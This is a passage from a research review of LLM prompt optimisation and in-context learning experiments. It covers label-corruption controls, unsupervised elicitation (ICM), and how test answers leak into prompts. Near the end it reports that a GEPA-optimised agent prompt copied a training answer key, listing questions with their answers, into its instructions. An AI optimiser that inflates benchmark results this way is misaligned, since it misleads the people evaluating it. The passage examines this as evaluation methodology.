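| LiveBench-Math | 58.20 | 60.97 | 61.84 | 64.13 |
| Average | 53.03 | 57.14 | 58.67 | 65.22 |

On IFBench, HoVer and PUPA, MIPROv2 did better without demonstrations than with them, and its instructions came within 3 points of GEPA's. This supports the view that newer models don't need demonstrations on some tasks. On HotpotQA, however, MIPROv2's instructions improved results only when combined with demonstrations. GEPA's 31-point lead there over the instruction-only version accounts for nearly two-thirds of its average lead.

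### Whether GEPA's rivals had the same data

Agrawal and colleagues compared rival optimisers under mostly matched conditions. They used the same training, validation and test questions throughout. They also recorded how many model runs MIPROv2 needed on each benchmark and capped GEPA at that number, with a discrepancy of at most about 10%.

The feedback was less equal. On HotpotQA, the feedback to GEPA's rewriting model identified the relevant articles that the system had not yet found. This labelled information is much richer than a score, and the paper describes MIPROv2 as working from scores. Two other methods, TextGrad and Trace, also received GEPA's written feedback but could not use it separately for each prompt in the system. They gained 6.11 and 3.27 points, so the feedback alone does not explain GEPA's lead.

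The unoptimised baseline used no labelled data. On HotpotQA, its one-line prompts were compared with prompts that an optimiser built using 150 training and 300 validation questions. The gain measures what an optimiser can do with 450 labelled questions, relative to a baseline that wasn't given even three of them as demonstrations.

GEPA's results lack the right-hand column of the two-by-two design, because no run added demonstrations to either GEPA's instructions or the unoptimised prompts. GEPA's search for instructions beat MIPROv2's search for both instructions and demonstrations. However, the results do not show how much GEPA's instructions would help someone who already had demonstrations, or whether demonstrations would have raised GEPA's score.

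GEPA's instructions also contain more than general advice. Its rewriting model has a standing instruction to look for specialised facts about the task and write them into the new prompt. The resulting prompt for writing the final HotpotQA answer ends with three questions and their correct answers. One asks what type of company Zipcar is and gives "car-sharing company". The rest of the prompt consists of written rules, as Agrawal and colleagues stress, and the three pairs mainly show how short an answer should be. But MIPROv2's demonstrations were worth 20 points on HotpotQA. To test whether GEPA's 31-point gain there comes from declarative instructions, one would want to see its score without the three pairs and the unoptimised prompt's score with them.

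Agrawal and colleagues also used prompts that GEPA had developed for Qwen3 8B on GPT-4.1 Mini without changes, and performance improved by 9.00 points. The instructions are therefore unlikely to just exploit the quirks of one model. The gain could still come from better information rather than a better method, because facts about a task are useful to any model.

### Written instructions against the examples behind them

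A more direct way to equalise the data is to give both sides the same labelled examples and vary only how they are presented. In *Prompt-MII*, Xiao, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write an instruction from a handful of labelled examples in one attempt. A second model then classified new texts using either that instruction or the raw examples as demonstrations. Both prompts listed the permitted labels. The table gives results averaged over 90 datasets in macro-F1, a score from 0 to 1 that weights rare and common labels equally.

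| Labelled examples | Llama 3.1 8B, raw examples | Llama 3.1 8B, written instruction | Qwen2.5 7B, raw examples | Qwen2.5 7B, written instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.347 | 0.388 | 0.363 | 0.409 |
| 10 | 0.385 | 0.415 | 0.403 | 0.434 |
| 20 | 0.406 | 0.433 | 0.431 | 0.441 |
| 50 | 0.424 | 0.416 | 0.463 | 0.432 |
| 100 | 0.430 | 0.405 | 0.482 | 0.424 |

On both models, the written instruction did better with up to 20 examples, and the raw examples did better with 50 or more. Performance with the raw examples kept improving as their number grew, while performance with the written instruction levelled off and then fell slightly, probably because a page of text can't hold everything that 100 examples contain.

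The paper's main result is that its instructions match demonstrations with a prompt one-thirteenth as long. This is based on Llama, where an instruction written from 20 examples scored 0.433 and a prompt with 100 raw examples scored 0.430. The claim is fair as far as the cost of running the model is concerned, and the instruction also needed fewer labels. But when both methods use 100 examples, the raw examples score higher on both models.

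Even with equal numbers of demonstrations, the comparison is not fully matched, because the model that writes the instructions was trained on 3,430 other datasets. Before that training, its instructions for Llama scored lower than the raw demonstrations at every count, for instance 0.343 against 0.406 with 20 demonstrations. The advantage of written instructions in the upper rows therefore depends on this training, which has no equivalent for the demonstrations.

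Xiao and colleagues also tried GEPA on the same data. With 100 labelled examples, it scored 0.299 on Llama and 0.347 on Qwen, far below prompts containing the raw examples. They suggest that small models may be poor at learning from their own mistakes, and that classification depends more on patterns across many examples than on individual errors. GEPA's success with instructions alone does not extend to these models and tasks. This experiment also did not combine the written instruction and the raw examples in one prompt, so it did not test whether their benefits overlap.

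### What the rewriting model sees

Labelled examples can shape an instruction without appearing in it. They may influence what the rewriting model writes, and they also determine which of its drafts are kept. In *What Should the Reflector See?* (September 2026), Zhou and Cheng separated these two effects. They used Qwen3.5-9B both to answer questions and to rewrite prompts, on five datasets, with a search modelled on GEPA.

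In each round, a model answered 20 training questions using the current prompt. The rewriting model received groups of three of these questions, with the answers and feedback, and wrote one new prompt per group. A new prompt went on to the validation set only if it scored higher than the old one on the three questions it was written from. When the rewriting model received only failures, the final prompts scored 8.0 points higher on average than the starting prompts. When it received only the current instruction and a task description, with no examples, the average gain was 1.4 points.

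The version without examples also dropped the three-question check, so that contrast does not isolate the effect of seeing the examples. Zhou and Cheng ran another version that hid the examples from the rewriting model but kept the check, and it gained 4.5 points. A version with the same check that showed the rewriting model an ordinary mix of successes and failures gained 3.6. On average, then, seeing a typical sample of examples did not help the rewriting model, and the labelled questions helped by filtering out bad drafts.

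The 8.0-point gain for failures also comes mostly from one dataset, LiveBench-Math, where accuracy rose from 34.0% to 67.7%. Over the other four datasets the average gain was 1.5 points, compared with 2.5 for the version with hidden examples and the check. Zhou and Cheng ran each search only once per dataset, and repeated tests of an unchanged starting prompt on GPQA differed by about a point, so gaps this small are weak evidence of a real difference.

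They also tested the kind of instruction that GEPA gives its rewriting model. One version told the model to record facts and formulas from the examples, and another forbade this. Recording them raised scores by only 0.9 points on average. The difference was largest on HotpotQA, where the version that recorded facts scored 43.6%. With the other version, the search found nothing better than the starting prompt, which scored 37.3%. This is a single search with a small model, but it fits the suspicion that part of GEPA's gain on the same benchmark came from information in the rewritten instruction.

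## Spoiling the demonstrations to see what they contribute

Running two instructions with the same demonstrations, as in the two-by-two design, shows how much the demonstrations raise a score, but not which of their properties is responsible. To find out, researchers use corruption controls, which keep the demonstrations but spoil one property, such as the correctness of the labels.

In the library example, eight demonstrations raised the old prompt's accuracy from 70% to 76%. Suppose the staff shuffle the department labels among those eight letters. If accuracy stays at 76%, the demonstrations were probably helping by showing what a letter and an answer look like. If it falls back to 70%, the model was probably using the labels, for instance to learn the library's rule about late fees.

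The result can be expressed as the share of the demonstrations' gain that survives:

share kept = (S_spoiled − S_zero) / (S_correct − S_zero)

S_zero is the score without demonstrations, and the other two are the scores with spoiled and correct demonstrations. A share of 1 means that spoiling the property did not lower the score, and a share of 0 means that the whole gain disappeared. The share is negative if the spoiled demonstrations push the score below S_zero, and it is unreliable if even the correct ones barely help.

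| Change | What it removes | What it leaves | What an unchanged score suggests | What it does not show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random labels | The link between inputs and labels | Typical inputs, the set of labels, the format | The model did not need correct labels for this task | That it couldn't learn from them on an unfamiliar task |
| Flipped labels, all consistently wrong | Agreement with what the model already knows | A consistent rule, the format | The model relied on prior knowledge | That the demonstrations had no effect |
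| Meaningless labels, such as numbers | The meaning of the labels | A consistent rule | The model can learn the rule from the demonstrations | That it does so when the labels have meaning |
| One identical label | Variety among the labels | Typical inputs, the format | The model did not need to see every label | That correct labels never help |
| Invalid reasoning steps | Sound logic | The topic, the layout, often the final answer | The model did not need sound reasoning to imitate | That its own reasoning is unnecessary |
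| Steps out of order | The sequence of the reasoning | The facts and numbers | The model did not need to see the right order | That it can answer without ordering its own steps |
| Irrelevant examples | Similarity to the test question | The format of a worked answer | Similarity was not needed | That correct, similar examples would not be better |

A fall in the score is also ambiguous. A wrong label removes correct information and adds false information, so if a model follows its demonstrations, wrong labels can lower its score by more than correct labels raised it.

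### Random labels on familiar tasks

In 2022, Min and colleagues reported that most of the gain from demonstrations remains when the demonstrations have random labels. They tested six language models, the largest of which was GPT-3, and used two methods with each. The direct method picks the most probable label given the text, and the channel method picks the label that makes the text most probable. Each prompt contained 16 demonstrations, with labels that were either correct or drawn at random from the permitted ones.

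Across 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets, random labels lowered scores by 0 to 5 points for nearly all models. The drop averaged 2.6 points in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice. Other changes often had larger effects. Replacing the inputs with sentences from an unrelated source lowered scores by 3 to 16 points in most of the tests, and replacing the labels with random English words lowered them by 5 to 16 points under the direct method. Demonstrations with only inputs or only labels gave scores close to, or below, those with no demonstrations.

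Min and colleagues concluded that demonstrations mostly help a model recover an ability it gained in training. The usual zero-shot baseline also looks weak, because anyone with a few unlabelled examples can attach random labels to them and get nearly the few-shot score.

Yoo, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Ground-Truth Labels Matter*, replied that the averages hid large differences. They varied the percentage s of demonstrations with correct labels and fitted a straight line to the results:

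accuracy = β₀ + β₁ · s

Over 17 classification datasets, the slope β₁ averaged 0.309 in their set-up, so going from all correct to all wrong labels lowered the score by about 31 points on average. Slopes for single datasets ranged from slightly below zero to 0.815, with the highest on a hate-speech dataset. They also proposed a ratio for comparing tasks, which equals 1 minus the share kept under random labels.

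The two papers' results differ partly because of their methods. Yoo and colleagues found that the channel method, which produced many of the earlier results, is less sensitive to wrong labels. They also found low sensitivity on tasks that the models could barely do. Min and colleagues acknowledge that, under the direct method, several of their models were not significantly better than guessing on many of the classification datasets, so random labels could not have lowered those scores much.

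The size of the answer set also matters. In *When Demonstrations Fail*, Piao, Liao and colleagues (2026) shuffled the labels of audio demonstrations for two models that accept sound. The models still followed the demonstrated format, and they picked the right emotion from four labels about as well as before. But they made noticeably more errors when transcribing speech, which has no short list of possible answers.

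### Larger models and flipped labels

Random labels are a weak test of whether a model follows its demonstrations, because when there are only two possible labels, about half of the random ones are still correct. Flipping every label is a stronger test. Jerry Wei, Jason Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, flipped the labels in the demonstrations but kept the original labels for scoring. A model that ignores the demonstrated rule keeps its accuracy, while one that follows it perfectly gets nearly everything wrong.

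With 16 demonstrations per label, flipping the labels cut text-davinci-002's accuracy from 90.3% to 22.5%. Guessing would have scored 50%, so the model had learned the reversed rule and applied it. Smaller models lost little accuracy and seldom fell below chance. Further training on instructions made models less likely to follow the flipped labels. The original PaLM models fell as low as 31%, but the instruction-trained versions never fell clearly below chance.

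A low score here is evidence of learning, so readers need to know which labels a study used for scoring. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) counts the flipped label as the right answer. Under that rule, 22.5% on a two-label task would become 77.5% if the model always gave one of the two labels.

Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, distinguished two ways a model might use demonstrations. It can recognise a task it already knows, or it can learn a new rule from the input-label pairs. They measured recognition with random labels, which leave no rule to learn. To measure learning, they removed the instructions and replaced the labels with numbers, letters or symbols. They drew a new assignment for every prompt because models tended to associate even "0" with "negative".

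Across 16 datasets and three model families, accuracy with random labels was well above chance even for the smallest models, but it barely rose with model size or the number of demonstrations. Accuracy with meaningless labels increased with both. With 16 demonstrations, two of the largest models did as well with meaningless labels as with correct ones. Pan and colleagues caution that such a model may still be matching the symbols to a concept it already has, which would be an advanced form of recognition.

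These experiments explain why Min and colleagues' result doesn't extend to every model. A small model may keep its score under random labels because it can do little except recognise the task, while a larger one may lose more because it also uses the labels. Finding out whether correct labels affect a current model's score therefore requires running the random-label control on that model.

### The same label on every demonstration

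Even models that tolerate random labels can fail if all the labels are the same. Liu's *In-Context Fixation* (May 2026) tested six base models (models not further trained as assistants) with 0.8 to 8 billion weights. In the main task, the models read a description such as "barks, fetches sticks" and chose between "dog" and "cat". When all eight demonstrations were labelled "cat", no model exceeded 12% accuracy on dog descriptions. With a balanced mix of labels, accuracy was between 51% and 86%.

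These figures cover only the animal missing from the labels. A model that always answers "cat" gets every cat description right, so its accuracy over both animals would be about 50%. That is still well below the 90% to 100% zero-shot accuracy Liu reports for the models checked. The largest model's accuracy on dog descriptions was 42% when seven of the eight labels were "cat" and 0% when all eight were. Placing one correctly labelled dog example last, just before the question, restored accuracy to 100%, but placing the same example first had no effect.

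Liu's explanation is that a model treats the words in the label position as the list of permitted answers. When the labels were "foo", "bar" and three other nonsense words, four models gave those five words 42% to 67% of the probability and "dog" less than 0.2%. Random labels usually still include every permitted answer, which may be why they do less harm. In a version with four animals, accuracy was about 45% to 73% with random labels and zero when every label was the same.

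The result may not carry over to chat models. One instruction-trained Llama model, used with its normal chat format, had a gap of only 18 points between balanced and identical labels, and a Qwen model did better with identical labels.

If a researcher builds a random-label control by independently giving each of k demonstrations one of two equally likely labels, the chance that all the labels are identical is 1/2^(k−1). That is 1 in 128 for eight demonstrations, but 1 in 2 for two. With few demonstrations, researchers should therefore fix the number of each label in advance and shuffle only their positions.

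### How internal coherence maximisation works

Random labels can also test methods meant to find good labels. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) introduced internal coherence maximisation (ICM), which uses a base model to label a dataset without human help. Those labels can then serve as demonstrations or fine-tuning data. The aim is to bring out abilities that people can't check or supply reliable labels for.

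ICM looks for a set of labels D that fit together. Its score is

U(D) = α · P(D) − I(D)

P(D) adds up the log probability that the model gives to each label when it sees all the other labelled items as demonstrations. I(D) counts contradictions, such as two different answers to one sum that are both labelled "True", and α sets the balance between the two terms. Without I(D), the search could score well by giving every item the same label. It proceeds as follows:

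1. Give random labels to a few items, typically eight, and repair any contradictions.
2. Pick an item and give it the label that the model finds most probable, with the other labelled items as demonstrations.
3. Repair any contradictions that the new label causes.
4. Keep the change if U(D) rises. If it falls, keep the change only with a certain probability, which shrinks as the search goes on.

Wen and colleagues used four tasks. The model judged whether solutions to maths problems were right (GSM8K), whether answers to questions that invite common misconceptions were true (TruthfulQA), which of two replies was more helpful and harmless (Alpaca), and which of two blog posts a man had written (the Gender dataset).

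Zero-shot accuracy on GSM8K, TruthfulQA and Alpaca was often no better than guessing. ICM matched training with correct labels on the first two, and on Alpaca it beat training with crowd workers' labels. On Gender, it reached 80% accuracy, compared with 60% for human annotators.

### What random labels achieved without the search

In January 2026, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues tested the parts of ICM separately, using Llama 3.1 models, to see which produced these gains. One of them, Fabien Roger, had also worked on the original paper. They started with the randomly labelled demonstrations from step 1.

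Those demonstrations alone recovered 53% to 93% of the gap between zero-shot prompting and prompting with many correctly labelled examples. These figures are for prompts with just two demonstrations. On Alpaca, one demonstration with a random label came within a point of the score with correct labels. On GSM8K, four demonstrations with random labels scored about 61%, roughly 10 points above zero-shot, while correct labels reached about 68%.

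A second simple method, called bootstrapping, closed more of the gap. The model labels some items zero-shot, then those predictions become the demonstration labels for the next round, and so on. When Shrivastava and colleagues also removed contradictions between rounds, they closed 83% to 100% of the gap. Fine-tuning on labels from this combined method closed 91% to 99% of the gap between an untrained model and one trained on correct labels.

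ICM's gains may well be real elicitation, since nobody gave the model correct answers on GSM8K or Alpaca. But these results weaken the case for the elaborate search, because much of the gain could be had by showing the model what the task looked like. A fair baseline for ICM is therefore a prompt with random labels.

The Gender dataset was an exception. Random labels made the model perform significantly worse there than with zero-shot prompting, although one round of bootstrapping was enough to match correct labels. Shrivastava and colleagues also found a much smaller gap between zero-shot prompting and correct labels than the original paper reported. Their zero-shot accuracy was about 75%, compared with about 65% in the original, and correct labels gave about 78% instead of 80%. They suspect that differences in prompt format explain part of this.

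### Faults in the original experiments

The rule against contradictions leaked information about the correct labels on TruthfulQA. Wen and colleagues describe the rule as forbidding two different answers from both being true. But according to Shrivastava and colleagues, the rule used on this dataset required two answers to the same question to have matching predicted labels exactly when their correct labels matched.

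One question is about the biggest European city that does not host its national government. The proposed answers include London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg, all of which are false. Under the rule, these four must be either all true or all false, so recognising one obvious mistake is enough to label the others false. Shrivastava and colleagues kept the rule to compare results, so their own TruthfulQA scores with contradictions removed have the same flaw. The random-label prompts did not use the rule.

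The original prompts also ended with a stray space. Llama models usually encode a space as part of the next word, so in their training text a separate space mostly comes before a number. Given "The capital of France is" with a space at the end, the model continued with a distance in kilometres instead of "Paris". Removing the space improved zero-shot accuracy slightly and random-label accuracy more. This fault may have lowered the ICM scores in the comparison, which come from the original paper, so the comparison could understate ICM relative to the simpler methods.

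Shrivastava and colleagues could not correct for this, because they failed to reproduce ICM with its official code. On Alpaca, the accuracy of ICM's labels rose to about 75%, then fell to about 46% before the search had labelled all 256 items. On Gender, it reached about 65%, then drifted down to 60%. Stopping at the peak would be unfair, because finding the peak requires the correct labels, which ICM is meant to work without.

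Wen and colleagues confirmed that the settings were the same, and other researchers reported similar problems. But Wen and colleagues also state that one of them replicated the findings with separate code on a Claude model. The failure is therefore stronger evidence against the public version of ICM than against the idea behind it.

### Larger training sets and harder data

The original fine-tuning experiments used about 2,000 training examples. With about 30,000, training on correct labels improved accuracy by roughly another 10 points. The simpler unsupervised methods improved less or not at all, and some fell to 50–55%. Shrivastava and colleagues did not test ICM at this size. They suggest that the model learns something new from the larger training runs, whereas unsupervised methods only bring out what it already has. If so, ICM matched training on correct labels in the original experiments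 partly because they used too few examples.

Wen and colleagues had found a similar limit with a test they designed to be impossible. In their dataset of paired poems, the "better" poem was always the one that mentioned the sun. ICM did no better than guessing, because agreement among the model's own labels could not reveal that preference.

A follow-up, *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026), tests methods on datasets built so that the model's most obvious guess about the task is wrong. It includes random-label prompts as a baseline and uses bootstrapping instead of ICM, because bootstrapping took less compute and gave similar accuracy. In one test, the model had to judge whether political statements were true, but most methods sorted the statements by political leaning instead. No method reliably did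 well.

*3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, a summary of the work, describes two more kinds of failure. Unsupervised methods did poorly at spotting malicious computer commands even when half of the training examples were safe, and often did worse when nearly all of them were. When the data mixed maths solutions with political opinions, many methods were at least as confident about the opinions as about the solutions, and bootstrapping ended up marking all the politically liberal opinions as correct.

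Some of these datasets are artificial, and the follow-up did not test fine-tuning. Still, it shows why random labels worked so well on the earlier benchmarks. With random labels, the model has to work out the task for itself, and on GSM8K or Alpaca the obvious reading of the task is the intended one.

### Wrong answers for a prompt optimiser

Researchers can also give an optimiser spoiled examples. *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization* (Melcer, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studies methods that imitate the way neural networks learn from errors. A model compares an answer with the correct one, explains how the answer should change, works out how the prompt should change to achieve this, and rewrites the prompt. If this process learns from the errors, giving it wrong answers labelled as correct should produce worse prompts.

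The experiments used Claude 3.7 Sonnet on three datasets: science questions from GPQA Diamond, logic puzzles about liars from Web of Lies, and multistep arithmetic problems with invented operators. Each search had 30 training questions. To spoil the answers, Melcer and colleagues replaced each GPQA answer with the next option, picked Web of Lies answers at random, and added a random whole number between −10 and 10 to each arithmetic answer. They ran each search 30 times when it accepted every rewrite, and 5 times when it kept only rewrites that did better on validation questions.

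Melcer and colleagues found no significant harm from wrong answers on any dataset. Removing the answers did significant harm on Web of Lies, in the searches that accepted every rewrite, but not on the other two datasets. They think the optimiser mainly learns general advice, such as reasoning step by step, not concluding "unknown", or keeping answers short enough to fit the length limit. A wrong answer can still prompt such advice. On Web of Lies, for instance, it shows that the puzzle has a definite answer of a certain form.

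The finding of no harm is weaker for the searches with fewer runs. The statistical power, or chance of detecting a real effect, was 79% with 30 runs but only 12% with 5, even for a large effect of 0.8 standard deviations. All the comparisons could easily have missed a small loss.

An exploratory test did find harm in one case. On the arithmetic task, searches with wrong training answers did worse when the validation answers were also wrong (p = 0.0238, just under the threshold of 0.025). With five runs per condition, this is only a hint, but it fits Zhou and Cheng's finding that labelled questions helped mainly by filtering out bad drafts, so correct answers may matter more for choosing a prompt than for writing one.

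### Reasoning that does not follow

Chain-of-thought demonstrations also contain reasoning that can be spoiled. Wang, Min and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Understanding Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, rewrote the reasoning in the original demonstrations so that it no longer supported the answer. In one of them, Leah has 32 chocolates, her sister has 42, and they eat 35. The correct working adds 32 and 42, then subtracts 35 to get 39. The invalid version starts with the 10 more chocolates that the sister has, adds 35 to get 45, and subtracts an unexplained 6 to reach the same correct answer.

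Other versions kept the logic but put the steps in the wrong order, or used reasoning about different people, objects and numbers from those in the question. The table shows text-davinci-002's accuracy on 800 GSM8K questions and its score on Bamboogle, a set of questions that require combining two facts. The share of the gain that each version kept is calculated from these scores, using answer-only demonstrations instead of zero-shot as the baseline.

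| Reasoning in the demonstrations | GSM8K | Share kept | Bamboogle | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, answers only | 15.4 | – | 20.6 | – |
| Valid | 48.5 | – | 45.2 | – |
| Invalid | 39.5 | 73% | 39.4 | 76% |
| Steps out of order | 23.1 | 23% | 33.8 | 54% |
| Irrelevant to the question | 11.0 | −13% | 23.9 | 13% |

In the paper's main result, demonstrations with invalid reasoning achieve more than 80–90% of the performance of chain-of-thought prompting. That figure compares total scores, which include what the model scores without any reasoning. The invalid demonstrations retain closer to three-quarters of the gain from chain-of-thought prompting, which is still remarkable given that their logic is nonsense.

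In Wang and colleagues' question-by-question results on GSM8K, exactly one of the two prompts gave the right answer on 196 questions. The prompt with valid demonstrations was right on 134 of these, and the prompt with invalid demonstrations on 62. Chance would hardly ever produce so uneven a split. The results therefore count against their further claim that there is no strong connection between valid demonstrations and the quality of the model's answers.

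The stronger conclusion is that the model must already have had much of the skill, and the demonstrations mainly prompted it to write out relevant steps in order. When it reached a correct answer after invalid demonstrations, its own reasoning was almost always sound, so it can't have copied the logic from them. None of the changes had much effect on Flan-PaLM, a model trained on this kind of reasoning. *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains* (2023) reports a similar result on three BIG-Bench Hard tasks, again using demonstrations with nonsensical steps but correct final answers.

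### Examples from the wrong subject

Irrelevant reasoning greatly harmed performance in those tests, but whole examples from another subject may not. In analogical prompting, the model writes and solves a few problems similar to the question before answering it. Qin, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Relevant or Random*, asked the model to write unrelated problems instead.

With GPT-3.5, relevant examples gave 71.5% on GSM8K, while biology examples gave 75.3%. On MATH, a harder benchmark, the scores were 33.3% and 34.6%. But relevance seemed to help on five BIG-Bench Hard tasks, where relevant examples averaged 63.2% and examples of a different type from the task averaged 56.4%. The study has no zero-shot baseline, so we can't tell how much of any gain from relevant examples remained with irrelevant ones.

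Changing the topic had also changed the quality of the examples. Qin and colleagues checked 50 of each kind on MATH and found that the model had correctly solved 62% of its relevant problems and 86% of its random maths problems. To separate topic from correctness, they then placed the examples in new prompts as ordinary demonstrations and replaced only the answers. The table gives accuracy in percent.

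| Answers in the examples | GSM8K, relevant | GSM8K, random maths | MATH, relevant | MATH, random maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5's own | 71.2 | 72.0 | 37.0 | 39.2 |
| GPT-4's, mostly correct | 75.2 | 75.6 | 44.4 | 40.0 |
| Random numbers | 70.0 | 68.4 | 36.0 | 37.8 |

Qin and colleagues conclude that the accuracy of the examples matters but their relevance does not. Their GSM8K results support this, but their MATH results do not. On MATH, relevant examples did worse than random ones when GPT-3.5 supplied the answers, but 4.4 points better when GPT-4 did. Relevance may have helped on this harder benchmark even with GPT-3.5's answers, with its mistakes on the relevant problems hiding the benefit.

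## How answers leak into prompts and models

The argument's second premise is that no answers leaked. Matched demonstrations guard against one kind of leak, because a test answer copied into them helps both prompts. But answers can also leak through the instruction, the choice of prompt, the program that runs the model, or the model's training data, and each route needs its own test.

| Route | How the answer gets in | A test for it |
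|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | A test question, or a near-copy of one, appears among the worked examples | Compare demonstrations and test questions by meaning as well as by wording |
| Choice of prompt | Researchers pick the prompt using labelled questions that the method supposedly does without | Choose again using only the examples in the prompt |
| Rewritten instruction | An optimiser copies answers out of its feedback | Read the prompt, test it on new topics, and test it again without the copied text |
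| Stopping rule | A program compares each answer with the correct one and lets the model retry if it is wrong | Run the method without the comparison |
| Web search | The model finds the benchmark online during the test | Read the search log, or limit searches to a fixed collection |
| Training data | The model saw the test questions, or others like them, in training | Use questions written after the training data was collected |

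### Test questions among the demonstrations

Drawing demonstrations and test questions from separate pools keeps exact copies from appearing in both, but not near-copies. For example, a library user who gets no reply may send the same complaint again with a new date. If one version becomes a demonstration and the other a test item, the model only has to copy the label.

*When Benchmarks Leak* (2026) distinguishes three levels of contamination in training data: exact copies of test items, items with the same meaning, and items from the same source, such as the other half of a benchmark. The third level is harmless in demonstrations, because they are supposed to show questions of the same kind. A fair few-shot test must therefore exclude items with the same meaning but keep items of the same kind, and a program that compares wording can't tell the two apart.

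Optimisers add to the risk because they both see labelled questions and write examples. Mitra and Mahmud showed their optimiser every failure, success and validation item, and told it not to reuse any of the scenarios, even "paraphrased with different names". The optimiser in *Simplicity is Enough* (2026) has a similar rule against putting test inputs or expected outputs into the prompt. A language model may not follow these rules, so someone still has to check the prompts it writes.

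### Labelled questions behind a few-shot prompt

Labels can influence a result without appearing in the prompt. Perez, Kiela and Cho (2021) objected in *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models* that researchers were using large labelled datasets to choose prompts and then presenting the results as learning from a handful of examples.

They tested nine models, up to the largest GPT-3, on 41 kinds of fact, such as where a person was born. Each kind had about 12 candidate wordings, and each prompt included five demonstrations. To choose a wording with those five examples alone, they hid one example's answer, used the other four examples as demonstrations, and measured the probability the model assigned to the hidden answer. They repeated this for each example and kept the wording with the best average. They also tried a second method, in which the model predicted each answer from the examples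 before it.

Prompt wordings chosen by either method scored 5 to 7 points lower on average than those chosen with held-out answers. They closed only 20 to 40% of the gap between an average wording and the best one. With the largest GPT-3, the first method picked the best wording 21% of the time, compared with 9% for a random choice.

The wording chosen with more labels may well be better, so the gain may be real despite this leak. But the description of the method is false, because a user with five examples could not have found that wording. Perez and colleagues argue that researchers should compare such a method with methods that train on all the same labelled data. If researchers choose the prompt by its score on the test questions themselves, luck also inflates that score.

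### Correct answers as a stopping rule

In self-correction, a model answers a question, reviews its answer and tries again. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, found that some reported gains depended on a program that compared each answer with the correct one and stopped the process once the model was right. They reran the procedure with and without this help, allowing up to two rounds of revision. The table gives accuracy in percent.

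| Model and benchmark | First answer | Revised, with correct answers deciding when to stop | Revised twice, without correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 84.3 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 89.7 | 41.8 |
| GPT-3.5, HotpotQA | 26.0 | 29.0 | 25.0 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 97.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 85.5 | 80.0 |
| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0 | 59.0 | 43.0 |

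With the stopping rule, a correct answer cannot become wrong, so the score cannot fall, however badly the model reviews its work.

Knowing which answers are wrong can raise a score even if the new answers are random guesses. CommonSenseQA questions have five options, and GPT-3.5 first got 24.2% of them wrong. Suppose a program replaced each wrong answer with a random guess among the untried options, and guessed once more if that failed. Each round would correct a quarter of the original errors, raising the score from 75.8% to 87.9%. GPT-3.5's own revisions reached 89.7%, so knowing when to try again could account for 12.1 points of its 13.9-point gain.

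The harm from unaided revision depends more on the prompt. GPT-3.5's accuracy on CommonSenseQA collapsed with one review prompt, which Huang and colleagues suggest pushed the model towards plausible wrong options. With the mildest of three review prompts, GPT-4 Turbo lost only half a point, or one question in 200, on each of two benchmarks after two rounds. These are 2023 models, so the results are poor evidence about whether current models can check their own work, but the flaw in the comparison doesn't depend on the model.

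A stopping rule is fair if users will also have the check it relies on. A programmer can run tests on a model's code and send it back when they fail, but someone who wants the answer to a maths problem usually has nothing to compare it with. Correct answers can also help diagnose errors. *Can LLMs understand Math?* (2025) gives them to a model so that it can look for patterns in its mistakes. Any later claim of improvement would still need a test in which the model isn't given the answers.

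### A research agent tested on new topics

Lumer and colleagues, who split their data by topic to guard against copied answers, published their study in October 2026. Their agent answers questions from a fixed collection of news articles and cites its sources. One part of it plans the work and writes the report, and another searches the articles. GEPA revised the instructions for both. Each report received a score from 0 to 1:

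score = correct · (0.25 · links + 0.30 · relevance + 0.30 · support + 0.15 · numbering)

"Correct" is 1 if the report contains the right answer and 0 if it does not. The next three terms are the shares of citations that lead to a page in the collection, to a relevant page, and to a page that supports the claim. The last term checks the numbering of the references. A report with the right answer scores 0.85 if only half of its citations support their claims and the other terms are perfect. The same report would score 0 if its answer were wrong.

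Lumer and colleagues put all the questions from a source article in the same set, because a fact copied from one training question might answer another question about the same article. This gave 12 articles for training, 12 for validation and 254 for testing.

The fixed collection also stops the agent from finding the benchmark online. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) describes three degrees of this problem. A search may return web addresses that reveal the benchmark's name, material about the question that narrows the search, or a page with both the question and its answer. In the last case, the test measures only whether the agent can copy the answer.

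On the 24 validation tasks, GEPA's best prompt raised the average score from 0.672 to 0.874, a gain of 0.202. On the 500 test tasks, the average rose from 0.702 to 0.781, a gain of 0.079 with a 95% interval from 0.051 to 0.107. Anyone who reported the validation gain would have overstated the improvement by a factor of about 2.6. Lumer and colleagues then repeated the search with two more random seeds:

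| Search | Validation gain | Test gain |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.202 | 0.079 |
| Second | 0.290 | 0.130 |
| Third | 0.147 | 0.112 |

All three test gains were statistically significant and averaged 0.107, so the optimiser found something that works on new topics. But these topics come from the same news collection, and a rule such as citing only pages in the collection might not help elsewhere.

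### Whether the answer key earned anything

An answer key made up nearly half the words in the winning prompt. Under headings such as "Known Benchmark Facts", it listed training questions word for word with their answers and source addresses. One entry gave the number of languages a model supports, and another gave the date of a central bank's policy. The key appeared in the first revision that GEPA accepted and grew in later ones.

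Lumer and colleagues conclude that the answer key did not cause the gap between the validation and test gains, and that it produced no gain itself. The first conclusion follows almost directly from the split, because the validation topics also differed from the training topics, and a list of training answers could hardly have answered validation questions.

They attribute the gap instead to choosing the best of several prompts on only 24 tasks, using scores from language models that are not fully consistent. When they scored the prompts on the validation tasks again, correct answers rose from 21 to 24. A wrong answer reduces a task's whole score to zero, so those three tasks could account for about half of the 0.202.

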